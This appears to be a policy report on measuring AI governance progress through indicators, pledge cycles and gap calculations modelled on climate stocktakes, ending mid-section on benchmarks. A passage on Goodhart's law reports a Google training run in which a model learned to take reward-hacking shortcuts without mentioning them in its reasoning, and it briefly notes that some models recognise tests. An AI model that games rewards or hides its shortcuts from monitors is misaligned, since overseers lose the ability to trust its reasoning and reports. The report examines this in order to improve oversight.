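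An international review could use both steps, but the most common indicators are not necessarily the ones that measure danger. The original Brazilian list had seven headings, including the use of AI, research output, training and employment, and none was about harm. Governments that kept only the most common indicators would probably learn a lot about how fast AI is spreading but little about what goes wrong. The grid would help if the themes included the risks that governments worry about.

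Each chosen indicator then needs a sheet of rules that stays in force from one review to the next. It must specify the indicator's definition, unit, source, update interval and known bias, who computes the figure, and how to interpret a rise.

Published figures on computing power show why an indicator needs a definition before anyone tracks it. According to the UN Scientific Panel, the United States and China account for 90% of the 500 largest known AI clusters, yet Camelli and de Mooij, citing the UN's telecommunications agency, put those two and the EU at just "over half" of the world's most powerful data centres. They also report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. A data centre in Malaysia with an American operator counts for Malaysia in a figure by location and for the United States in a figure by operator.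 According to Centre for Future Generations' *CFG submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Nvidia controls most of the market for specialised AI chips, so a figure by chip supplier would differ again. Any of these could serve as an indicator of concentration, but a review that switched between them would report changes that had not happened.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. If more companies publish safety plans but the number of frontier developers grows even faster, the count of companies with plans rises while their share of developers falls. In its source entry, the sheet should separate whoever supplies the data from whoever computes the result, so that a company doesn't assess itself.

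Stating a known bias lets readers correct for it. A reviewer who counted only Western companies' safety frameworks would miss the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). To decide which documents count, the sheet could use the four elements that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies as common to rules on frontier AI: a safety plan that the company keeps up to date, public disclosure, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce risk.

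Governments should also agree on what a rise in each indicator means before they see any numbers, because afterwards each will prefer the reading that suits it. For some indicators, the sheet should record that a rise is neither good nor bad. The sheet also needs a rule for revisions, since a test that works in 2027 may be too easy by 2029. When the method changes, the secretariat should compute the old and new versions for the same year, so that readers can separate changes in AI from changes in the method.

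The table gives one candidate indicator for each family. The candidates vary widely in reliability, and governments would have to test each one before adopting it.

| Family | Indicator and unit | Source, and who computes it | Update | Known bias | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends | Length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the best public model succeeds half the time | An independent testing group runs the tasks and computes the figure | Every six months | Covers software only | AI can do more, for good or ill |
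| Incidents | Number of AI incidents in a calendar year that caused death, injury or a loss above a set sum | National regulators supply reports; the review's secretariat removes duplicates | Yearly | New reporting laws raise the count | More harm or more reporting |
| Safeguard adoption | Percentage of frontier developers whose published safety plan has all four elements | Companies publish the plans; two outside reviewers read each one | Yearly | A plan on paper may not be in use | More companies have made commitments that outsiders can check |
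| Institute capacity | Number of countries where a public body tested at least one frontier model that year | The institutes report; the secretariat checks and counts | Yearly | A brief test counts as much as a thorough one | More governments can check companies' claims |
| Compute concentration | Percentage of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters that is in the top two countries | An independent tracker collects public records and computes the share | Yearly | Secret clusters are missing | Fewer governments have the largest machines within reach of their laws |

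The institutes can already share such reports through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* describes as one of the summits' most tangible results. The incident row needs the most work. Reporting deadlines differ between jurisdictions, starting at 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, but a yearly count depends more on whether regulators define an incident the same way.

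### An invented review cycle

Everything in this example is invented, including the figures. Governments adopt the five sheets, hold a first review in 2028 and a second in 2030, and get these results:

| Indicator | 2028 | 2030 | Change on the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task | 40 hours | 640 hours | 16 times longer |
| Incidents | 200 | 300 | From 200 to 220 in countries that reported both times |
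| Safeguard adoption | 12 of 20 developers (60%) | 15 of 30 developers (50%) | Down 10 percentage points |
| Institute capacity | 6 countries | 9 countries | Up 3 |
| Compute concentration | 90% | 86% | Down 4 percentage points |

The raw incident count rose by half, but 80 of the 300 incidents came from countries that had no reporting law in 2028. In countries where the rules stayed the same, the count rose only 10%. The secretariat can correct for this because the sheet listed new reporting laws as a known bias. Safeguard adoption needs similar care, since a press release could truthfully announce that three more developers have safety plans and still mislead readers.

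The secretariat's collective finding might be that, since 2028, the software tasks AI can complete have become 16 times longer, while the share of frontier developers with a full safety plan has fallen from 60% to 50%. Harm has risen by about a tenth where reporting is comparable, and three more countries can test frontier models. The secretariat would not give a verdict, because nobody has agreed how many countries should be able to test models when AI can do four months of a programmer's work. The fall in safety plans would be the easiest part to act on, because few governments would argue that it is enough for half of frontier developers to have one.

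Suppose one country has four frontier developers, two of them without a full safety plan. In its 2028 pledge it promised to open a testing body, and it did, so it is one of the three new countries in the table. For 2030 it pledges to pass a law requiring every frontier developer to publish a plan with the four elements by the end of 2031. It also pledges that its testing body will examine at least three models a year. It makes no pledge on computing power because it has no large clusters. In an accompanying note, like the one parties to the Paris Agreement must submit, it explains that the fall from 60% to 50% prompted the law.

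The secretariat can now add pledges together, which looked impossible without an end goal. If the law works and nothing else changes, 17 of 30 developers will have full plans, or 57%. If other countries' pledges cover eight more companies, the total will reach 25, or 83%. The pledges can be added because each country wrote its own in the indicator's unit, just as climate pledges can be added in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The sheet would have to assign each company to one country, so that two governments don't claim the same one.

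This only works within a single indicator, and a pledge "to promote trustworthy AI" gives the secretariat nothing to count. A pledge cycle for AI would have to persuade governments to write at least part of each pledge in the units used in the sheets. It is doubtful that they would, since few have set measurable targets for AI. In the EU, Pelissari and colleagues found performance indicators only in the strategies of Finland, France and Hungary.

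### Five years or one

The Paris Agreement's five-year interval would be far too long for reviewing the capability figures. If task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, as the UN Scientific Panel estimates for certain software tasks, they would grow between 3 and 8 times longer in a year, and between 380 and 33,000 times longer in five. Even at the slower rate, AI systems would go from handling a one-hour task at one review to handling more than nine weeks of full-time work at the next. The trend may not last five years, but governments would want to know before then if it had slowed.

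The time between measurement and pledge also matters. In the first Paris cycle, 39 months passed between the start of data collection and the deadline for new pledges. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown nearly fiftyfold even at the slower rate. A three-year interval, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence, allows at least 35-fold growth between conferences, so its drafters had good reason to think they might have to shorten it.

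Yearly pledges, by contrast, would give a government too little time to pass a law, recruit testers and see whether either has made a difference. Most Paris parties were late even on a five-year cycle, and small foreign ministries would struggle to write a serious AI pledge every year on top of their climate work. Some indicators also change too slowly for a yearly review to be useful. A minister would learn very little from an increase from six testing countries to seven, and one large incident can distort a single year's count.

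The secretariat could publish the five indicators every year, with an extra update on capabilities in between, while governments revise their pledges every two years. Governments would then respond to two or three points on each trend instead of one, and the latest figures would be only months old. Two years is a compromise, and governments that found it too demanding could revise their pledges every three years and still have yearly data.

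The UN panel is the obvious body to handle the yearly tracking, because it already reports each year to the Global Dialogue. There is no obvious forum for the pledges. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum and note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Governments that want a pledge cycle may be able to propose one at the end of 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The panel's reports and the summaries of the Dialogue will set the terms for the consultations before that review, according to Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*.

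## Third view: a review needs something to measure against

A secretariat that published the same AI indicators every year could tell governments what had changed, but not whether anyone had fallen short. To identify a shortfall, it would need a requirement to compare the indicators with, and measuring trends more carefully would not provide one. On this view, governments should agree on some requirements, even modest ones, before they put much effort into collecting numbers.

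Governments seem to be slowly getting global emissions under control when emissions are compared with their own past, but not when they are compared with a temperature goal. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, and in 2025 they may have dipped, to 58.4 billion tonnes. For warming to return to 1.5 °C by 2100, emissions would have to fall by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035. Both sets of figures are in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the blog Desdemona Despair's reprint of the UN Environment Programme's summary.

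A trend often seems good or bad in itself only because readers already have a standard in mind. In the invented review cycle, the share of developers with a full safety plan fell from 60% to 50%, and one government responded with a law. It could do this because almost everyone assumes that every frontier developer should have a plan, which amounts to a target of 100% that nobody ever adopted. Readers have no such assumption about the length of software tasks, and a 16-fold increase there led to no pledge. If governments already rely on an unstated target, they may as well write it down so that others can dispute it.

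Failure to meet a written requirement is also harder to explain away than a bad trend. A minister embarrassed by a trend can pick a more favourable starting year, or say that things have got worse but are still tolerable, and nobody can show that this is wrong.

### How the Emissions Gap Report works

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published seventeen Emissions Gap Reports, the latest on 21 October 2026. Tandon and Keating's *UNEP* (2025), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains the method of the previous edition. UNEP estimates what the world will emit in a future year, such as 2030, under three different assumptions.

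It begins with current policies, and assumes that governments will do only what they have already legislated or adopted. The 2025 edition counted policies in place by November 2024, plus the reversals the United States had announced by September 2025.

Next, UNEP makes two estimates that assume governments keep their pledges. One includes only unconditional pledges, which countries intend to meet without help, and the other adds pledges that depend on outside support such as climate finance.

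UNEP works backwards from the temperature goal to get the last estimate. It uses climate scenarios to find how much the world could emit in 2030 and still have a 66% chance of keeping warming below a given limit.

Two subtractions follow. Emissions under the pledges, minus emissions on the path to the goal, give what UNEP calls the emissions gap. It is a gap in ambition, because it would remain even if every government kept its word. Emissions under current policies, minus emissions under the pledges, give the implementation gap, which shows how far governments are from keeping their word. The 2025 edition's figures for 2030, in billions of tonnes, were roughly these:

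| | Unconditional pledges only | Conditional pledges too |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition gap, to the 1.5 °C path | 20 | 18 |
| Implementation gap | 5 | 7 |
| Sum of the two | 25 | 25 |

The sums match because both columns cover the same distance, from current policies to the 1.5 °C path. A bigger promise moves part of that distance from the ambition gap to the implementation gap, but it doesn't reduce emissions until someone acts on it.

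A review that measured only whether countries keep their pledges would have recorded the US exit from the Paris Agreement in January 2026 as progress. Because the US pledge no longer counts, UNEP expected the exit to narrow the implementation gap by about 2 billion tonnes and widen the ambition gap by about the same amount.

Individual countries can look good for the same reason. When the new edition came out, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) noted that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve.

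Finally, UNEP uses a simple climate model to convert the emissions estimates into temperatures. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming this century of 2.3–2.5 °C if governments met all their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies. The 2026 edition still projects 2.8 °C under current policies, but 2.6 °C if all pledges are met and 2.1 °C in the most ambitious scenario. According to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. The pledges countries submitted after the previous edition made almost no difference.

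Some of the change in these figures comes from how they are calculated. The 2025 projections were 0.3 °C lower than the previous year's, and UNEP attributed a third of that improvement to changes in method.

The 2026 edition went further and replaced the path. Earlier editions had measured the gap to 1.5 °C against scenarios in which warming overshoots the limit by less than 0.1 °C. UNEP concluded that it was too late to keep the overshoot that small, so it now uses a path on which warming probably peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. That path requires emissions 45% below the 2025 level by 2035, while the new pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

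On the new path, the gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, assuming that countries also meet their conditional pledges, compared with 25 billion on the old path. More than a third of the gap disappeared because governments had failed for so long that the stricter path was no longer possible. UNEP published both numbers, so readers can see what happened. But an end goal may not give AI reviewers the fixed point some hope for, since the treaty's goal has not changed since 2015 and the distance to it still depends on which route experts consider open.

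An agreed goal does let outsiders check the calculations. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent research group, puts warming at 2.7 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, close to UNEP's results. Where a country's target allows more emissions than the country is expected to produce, the group uses the expected emissions instead, so the country gets no credit for a target it would meet anyway.

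### Gaps that reviewers of AI could calculate now

UNEP needs the temperature goal to calculate the ambition gap, but it could calculate the implementation gap from pledges and policies alone. AI reviewers have no such goal, but they can still compare the many promises companies and governments have made about AI with what happened.

They could also make comparisons that borrow a requirement from somewhere other than an end goal. Two look feasible, one about safeguards and one about public testing:

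| Gap | What reviewers would count | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery gap | Promises made, minus promises kept | Whoever made the promise |
| Safeguard gap | Models that their developers consider capable of severe harm, minus those whose safeguards outsiders have tested | The developers' own risk thresholds |
| Testing gap | New frontier models in a year, minus those that public institutes can test thoroughly | A rule that a public body tests every frontier model |

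Suppose a company has set a threshold for biological risk and announces that its new model has reached it. The company adds protections to stop the model from helping anyone make a weapon. If nine models worldwide have reached such a threshold, and outside testers have tried to break the protections on five of them, the safeguard gap is four. But each company writes its own threshold, so a company can shrink the gap by setting a higher one.

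Shared thresholds would give a review something to measure against, and governments have promised to work on them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risk, including when a model's capabilities would be dangerous without safeguards (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). These thresholds would be the closest thing AI has to a temperature limit. They would define what is too dangerous to leave without safeguards, but not how much total risk the world should accept.

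The testing gap depends on where the testers are as well as how many models they can test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that an AI safety institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, since these tests require security clearances and access to a model's inner workings. Suppose companies in one country release 20 frontier models in a year and companies in another release four. The first country's institute can test four models and the second's can test 14. If the institutes can test each other's models, they can cover 18 of the 24, which leaves a gap of six. If they can't, they will test only eight, and the gap is 16.

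The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the barrier isn't absolute. Reviewers could therefore publish both numbers, and governments would see from the difference what they could gain by letting each other's testers in.

All of these gaps can close in a year when the world becomes more dangerous, for instance because AI systems gain an ability that neither the companies' plans nor the institutes' tests covered.

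### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The delivery gap is the one reviewers could calculate today, because others have already done most of the work. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included the best-known American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

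According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models. The framework would define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and describe how the company would keep its models below that threshold. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

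Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document by a given date. It takes judgement to decide whether the document's thresholds are specific enough to bind the company. Until a company reaches its own threshold, nobody can test its promise to hold back a model, and the people best placed to notice when it does reach the threshold work for the company.

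The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, published a tracker when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. According to the summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The delivery gap is ten companies if only full delivery counts, and six if partial delivery is enough. Either count is defensible, but a review that chose between them after seeing the result would invite suspicion.

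The Midas Project (2025) also graded how well the companies had kept their promises. It gave even those that delivered in full no more than a B-, because it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. Six companies received an F. A minister who saw only the February count of kept promises would think that six companies were handling the matter well.

Four more companies joined later, making 20. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 companies had published safety policies by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework.

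METR's list contains ten of the original 16 companies, which leaves six without a policy ten months after the deadline. The tracker had also given six companies a failing grade in February. If they are the same six, then publicly missing the deadline and getting a failing grade did not lead any of them to publish a policy. That is discouraging for anyone who expects a review to work through embarrassment, although no government was asking these companies to explain themselves.

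An older set of promises allows a more detailed check. In 2023 and 2024, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the commitments. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had done what each indicator describes.

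The average score was 53%. The best company reached 83% and the worst 13%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security mostly don't develop models, so the promise hardly suited them. The 17% probably reflects both secrecy and neglect, and an outsider can't tell how much of each.

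Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the White House commitments, which were vaguely worded and gave nobody the job of monitoring delivery. They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would prove it has been met, and that companies report on what they did, for example after six months. If governments wrote their AI pledges to that standard, a secretariat could calculate the delivery gap in an afternoon, whereas a research team now has to make 480 separate judgements and the result is still quite uncertain.

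Wang and colleagues also want companies to show whether they did anything they would not have done without the commitments. A company could keep every commitment by promising only what it already does.

A company can also narrow the delivery gap by promising nothing, just as the United States narrowed the implementation gap by leaving the Paris Agreement. Reviewers could limit this problem by always publishing the share of frontier developers that have promised anything alongside the delivery gap. If a company drops its commitments, the gap may narrow, but the share will fall.

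### A trigger in place of a target

The Seoul promise to stop if a risk becomes intolerable suggests a standard that does not require an end goal. Governments could agree on what must happen if a certain condition arises. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals for international agreements on AI and propose a treaty of this type, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty.

The treaty would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test these models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings, while accredited private auditors examined the developers' security and risk management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to make sure that its development paused. Governments would check on each other by tracking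 chip sales, looking for large data centres by their energy use, and carrying out inspections. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models, and think the treaty can't be effective without the United States and China.

With a target, reviewers can measure how far the world is from where it should end up. A trigger specifies only what should happen if a condition arises, so reviewers can use one without knowing how safe AI ought to be overall. They need to know only whether the condition arose and whether governments responded. In a hypothetical first review, developers trained 40 models above the threshold. The institutes examined 34 of them and judged three to be unacceptable, and governments paused two of those three. The secretariat could report that six models went unexamined and that one developer carried on regardless, both of which are failures under a standard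 that every party had signed.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so some researchers want to revise the threshold every year and others every couple of months. Each revision would change how many models the treaty covers, so the number of unexamined models might rise simply because the threshold had changed.

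The harder problem is deciding what counts as "unacceptable". Climate scientists have a temperature limit that settles this argument about values, but the institutes would have to settle it themselves for each model. A government whose leading company faces a pause would then have a strong reason to attack the testers' findings. The UN panel keeps recommendations out of its report to avoid this danger.

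Governments could ease some of the pressure by setting a numerical limit in advance. American nuclear regulators aim for a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes might require developers to show that risks stay below set levels. But reactor engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody can put a credible probability on a model escaping human control. The UK's institute has stated that its tests cannot currently certify that an AI system is safe.

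So the result will often depend on who has to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. He wants tests so realistic that a bad result would persuade any policymaker, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed treaties of their own, would require developers to show that a model is safe, though they concede that nobody can yet fully meet that standard. Righetti's approach would rarely lead to a pause, while Miotti and Wasil's, applied strictly, would stop every advanced model.

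The draft provisions do not settle what happens when the institutes cannot decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. One sentence requires that they be convinced it does not, and the next requires a pause if they determine that it does. An undecided model fails the first requirement without triggering the pause, and the 2025 models that raised the worry about biological weapons were of this kind. A treaty that left this open would lead to a dispute over the first such model, and a review based on it would have to list undecided models separately.

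## Fourth view: indicators will mislead

Pledge cycles and gap calculations both depend on counting, and some people who study international scorekeeping expect the counting to do harm. In their view, even an accurate number can mislead, because governments, companies and journalists who judge performance by it change what they do and what they notice. The number may then keep improving while the problem gets worse. Governments might be better off with a written assessment by experts than with five numbers that everyone remembers.

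Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, argue that anyone who produces an influential indicator takes part in governing. One of their examples is Doing Business, a World Bank ranking of 183 countries by how easily a firm could do things like start up or enforce a contract. Countries scored better if these tasks, and firing a worker, were fast, cheap and simple. The scoring relied on a contested theory of good law, but readers mostly saw a country's rank. The Bank used five of the ten indicators when it scored countries for aid, and even critics agree that the ranking prompted many governments to change their laws. Georgia, which did well, advertised its success in newspapers.

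Indicators also look more reliable to the people who make decisions than to the staff who collect the data. The staff know where they had to guess, but each summary for someone more senior mentions fewer of those guesses. Davis and colleagues looked at how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* covered four well-known indicators. Journalists discussed the indicator itself in the first year or two, but a few years later they mostly reported it as a fact about a country.

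An AI indicator called "safeguard adoption" could mislead in the same way. The invented sheet for it warns that a company may not follow its published safety plan, but by the third review few ministers would still be reading the sheet, and they would remember only that half of developers have safeguards.

Part of this critique doesn't apply to a stocktake that names nobody. Davis and colleagues write about ranked data, and much of the pressure they describe comes from a country seeing itself below its neighbours. A collective finding removes that pressure, but its name can still mislead and the uncertainty behind it can still get lost.

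### Counting what is easy

World leaders adopted a broad declaration on poverty in 2000, and the UN tried to turn it into results that anyone could check by 2015. The resulting Millennium Development Goals had eight goals, 21 targets and about 60 indicators. *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) summarises 11 case studies of how these numbers affected policy.

The UN chose three indicators for child mortality, and one was the proportion of children immunised against measles. By the estimates the case study cites, measles caused only about 4% of deaths among under-fives, so a health ministry could have vaccinated every child against it without addressing the causes of the other 96%. The case study suggests that the choice of this indicator may have had more to do with how easy the vaccination is.

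Other goals narrowed in the same way. Hunger became mainly a matter of calories. Gender equality came down to a few measures, such as the ratio of girls to boys in school, and most of what governments had agreed at the 1995 UN conference on women in Beijing was left out. Some targets had little effect. Despite the hunger target, agriculture's share of the aid that donors could assign to a sector fell from 7% in 1995–2000 to 5% in the years after.

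The history of the Millennium Development Goals suggests that it may be hard to track AI indicators without turning them into targets for each country. The UN introduced the goals to harmonise reporting on the world as a whole, but by 2005 it was urging individual countries to rewrite their poverty strategies to meet them. The numbers came from extrapolating global trends, so countries that started further behind, as many in Africa did, were more likely to be called failures.

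The Global Health Security Index is a more famous case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and Johns Hopkins University published it in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. It scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for an epidemic, using public information such as laws, plans and reports on laboratories. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had some of the worst death tolls among rich countries. Aitken and colleagues reported in 2020 that countries with higher scores tended to have a heavier burden of COVID-19.

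That verdict came too early. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to record a larger share of their deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths. The index was therefore informative on average, although it was a poor guide to the country it ranked first. A reviewer can score a published plan by reading it, but it is much harder to score whether leaders will follow it or the public will trust them.

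Using several imperfect measures helps here if at least one is close to the outcome people care about. The other two indicators for child mortality were death rates, so anyone who read all three could see whether fewer children were dying. Such a measure is harder to find for an AI review, because the harms that worry governments most have not happened yet, but the review could still avoid the worst indicators. In *The Power of Numbers*, a later paper from the same project, Fukuda-Parr and Yamin (2015) accept that any number simplifies but add that badly chosen indicators distort policy far more than necessary. The earlier paper recommends asking whether an indicator responds to policy as well as whether the data exist.

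Publishing the method helps less with this problem. It lets specialists object to a poor choice, but it doesn't produce the missing data, and most readers won't read the annex.

### Improving the number instead of the thing

Even a well-chosen indicator can mislead once people act on it. In the 1970s, when central banks were trying to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

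Indicators mislead because they track what they stand for only under the conditions in which someone first compared the two. People under pressure to improve an indicator look for the easiest way to move it, which may have nothing to do with what it stands for.

Google gave an unusually clear example in October 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of common problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing the task properly. For instance, it might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

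According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who watched only the first figure would reasonably have seen progress. At the start, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so the number it mentioned was a fair guide to the number it took. Once the penalty was added, the model could avoid losing points either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Training pushed it towards the second, which made the figure a less reliable guide.

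A rough calculation shows how far apart the two figures can get. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and the number then grew by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop must therefore come from the model using fewer telltale words, not from it discussing fewer shortcuts. Even someone who treated the indicator as a measure of how often the model openly discussed shortcuts could have misread it, because it tracked the model's vocabulary.

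Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google treats the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

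Nobody at Google was trying to make the figure look better. Indicators can mislead a stocktake even when companies are honest and inspectors are tough, though governments tend to think of Goodhart's law as a problem of cheating. If an international review asked developers how often their models discuss taking shortcuts, the developer whose training had most thoroughly suppressed such talk would honestly report the best number.

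Google caught the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A second measure helps against Goodhart's law when the pressure on the first one doesn't reach it. Adding more measures of the same kind would not have helped, since any count based on the model's reasoning would have improved for the same bad reason. A review of company safety plans has the same weakness. Reviewers could also track the plans' length, detail and date of revision, but a company could improve all of them by hiring a better writer. Outside tests of the safeguards would be much harder to pass that way.

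Publishing the method can make matters worse, because it tells everyone exactly which number to improve. Some of the detail, such as the questions in a test, may have to stay secret until the review is over. (Models that can recognise a test cause a related problem for capability figures.)

Retiring an indicator is the more natural remedy. Reviewers would drop the count of hacking words as soon as they learned that training had affected the model's reasoning, but to learn that, they need to know how the developer trained the model. The sheet for any indicator based on a model's behaviour should therefore include a question about whether the developer trained against it, directly or by accident.

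### Pressure on the people who compile it

A good indicator that nobody has gamed can still mislead if someone pressures the people who calculate it. Sometimes the pressure is public. In 1991, the UN's *Human Development Report* ranked countries by freedom, using data from the American academic Charles Humana. Developing countries protested in the General Assembly that the UN had adopted one person's or one society's idea of freedom. UN staff then built a replacement that covered 102 countries without ranking them and gave averages only for groups of countries. They withdrew it after a year because of the political backlash.

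The replacement's fate is more worrying for supporters of a stocktake than the original's. Averages for groups of countries are close to the collective findings that the Paris rules prescribe, and leaving out countries' names did not protect those averages.

Pressure can also correct a bad indicator. Trade unions, the UN's labour agency and members of the US Congress campaigned against the part of Doing Business that covered hiring and firing, which they thought encouraged poor countries to dismantle protections for workers. The Bank's independent evaluators backed the main complaint in 2008. A year later, the Bank agreed to stop using that indicator in its aid scores and to revise it.

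In the case that ended Doing Business, by contrast, the pressure was private. In 2021, the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities in the data, concluded that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Staff changed some of China's data, and China ranked 78th instead of 85th. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when staff prepared the 2018 edition, rejected the findings about her own role. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

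A move of seven places is small, and no outsider could have noticed it from the published table. The same could happen with AI indicators. The secretariat that counts incidents has to decide which reports are duplicates, and whoever judges safety plans has to decide whether a vague threshold counts. If a secretariat depends on a few governments for money, or on a few companies for data, they could ask it to reconsider a borderline case. States will also fight over which indicators to include.

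Using several indicators does little against this, since a superior who can pressure one team can usually pressure the next. The right remedies are audits and methods published in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation. But the history of Doing Business shows that an audit does little if nobody acts on it. The evaluators who criticised the labour indicator in 2008 also said the project was too opaque about how it built its indicators and had no systematic process for validating its information, yet the edition that favoured China came out nine years later.

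Competition may be a stronger check. Davis and colleagues suggest that public bodies could pay for rival indicators, and that organisations which already hold a lot of power might leave the measuring to others. The World Bank, for example, both lent money to countries and ranked them. Climate Action Tracker provides a rival indicator in climate policy. Its warming projections are close to UNEP's and don't need any government's approval. An AI review could ask two groups with different funders to compute each figure from the same records, and publish both results when they differ.

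Dropping misleading indicators is risky, because governments will also call for dropping indicators they dislike. The UN dropped its freedom figures under political pressure, while the World Bank dropped Doing Business after an investigation found that its data were unsound. A secretariat under pressure could present a political decision as one about data quality. Governments could make this harder by agreeing at the outset on what evidence justifies dropping an indicator, giving the decision to people from outside the countries and companies it covers, and requiring a final edition that explains what went wrong.

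## Can capability trends still be measured?

Capability figures can lose their value because AI models outgrow the tests, even if nobody games the figures or pressures the people who compile them. If governments had picked a demanding test in 2024 and repeated it every year, the leading models would probably be close to full marks by now, and the next few reviews would show a flat line, which a minister could easily mistake for a slowdown in progress.

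### How a score is produced, and why it flattens

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Testers give a model each item, mark the answers (usually with a program) and report the percentage correct. The score depends on the model's ability and on how hard the items are, and it can't exceed 100%.

Exam designers separate ability from difficulty with a logistic curve. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the test-taker's ability and d the difficulty of the question. Turned round, a − d = ln(p / (1 − p)), so any score p converts into a distance above or below the difficulty of the test:

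| Score | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 0.99 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 98% | 3.89 |

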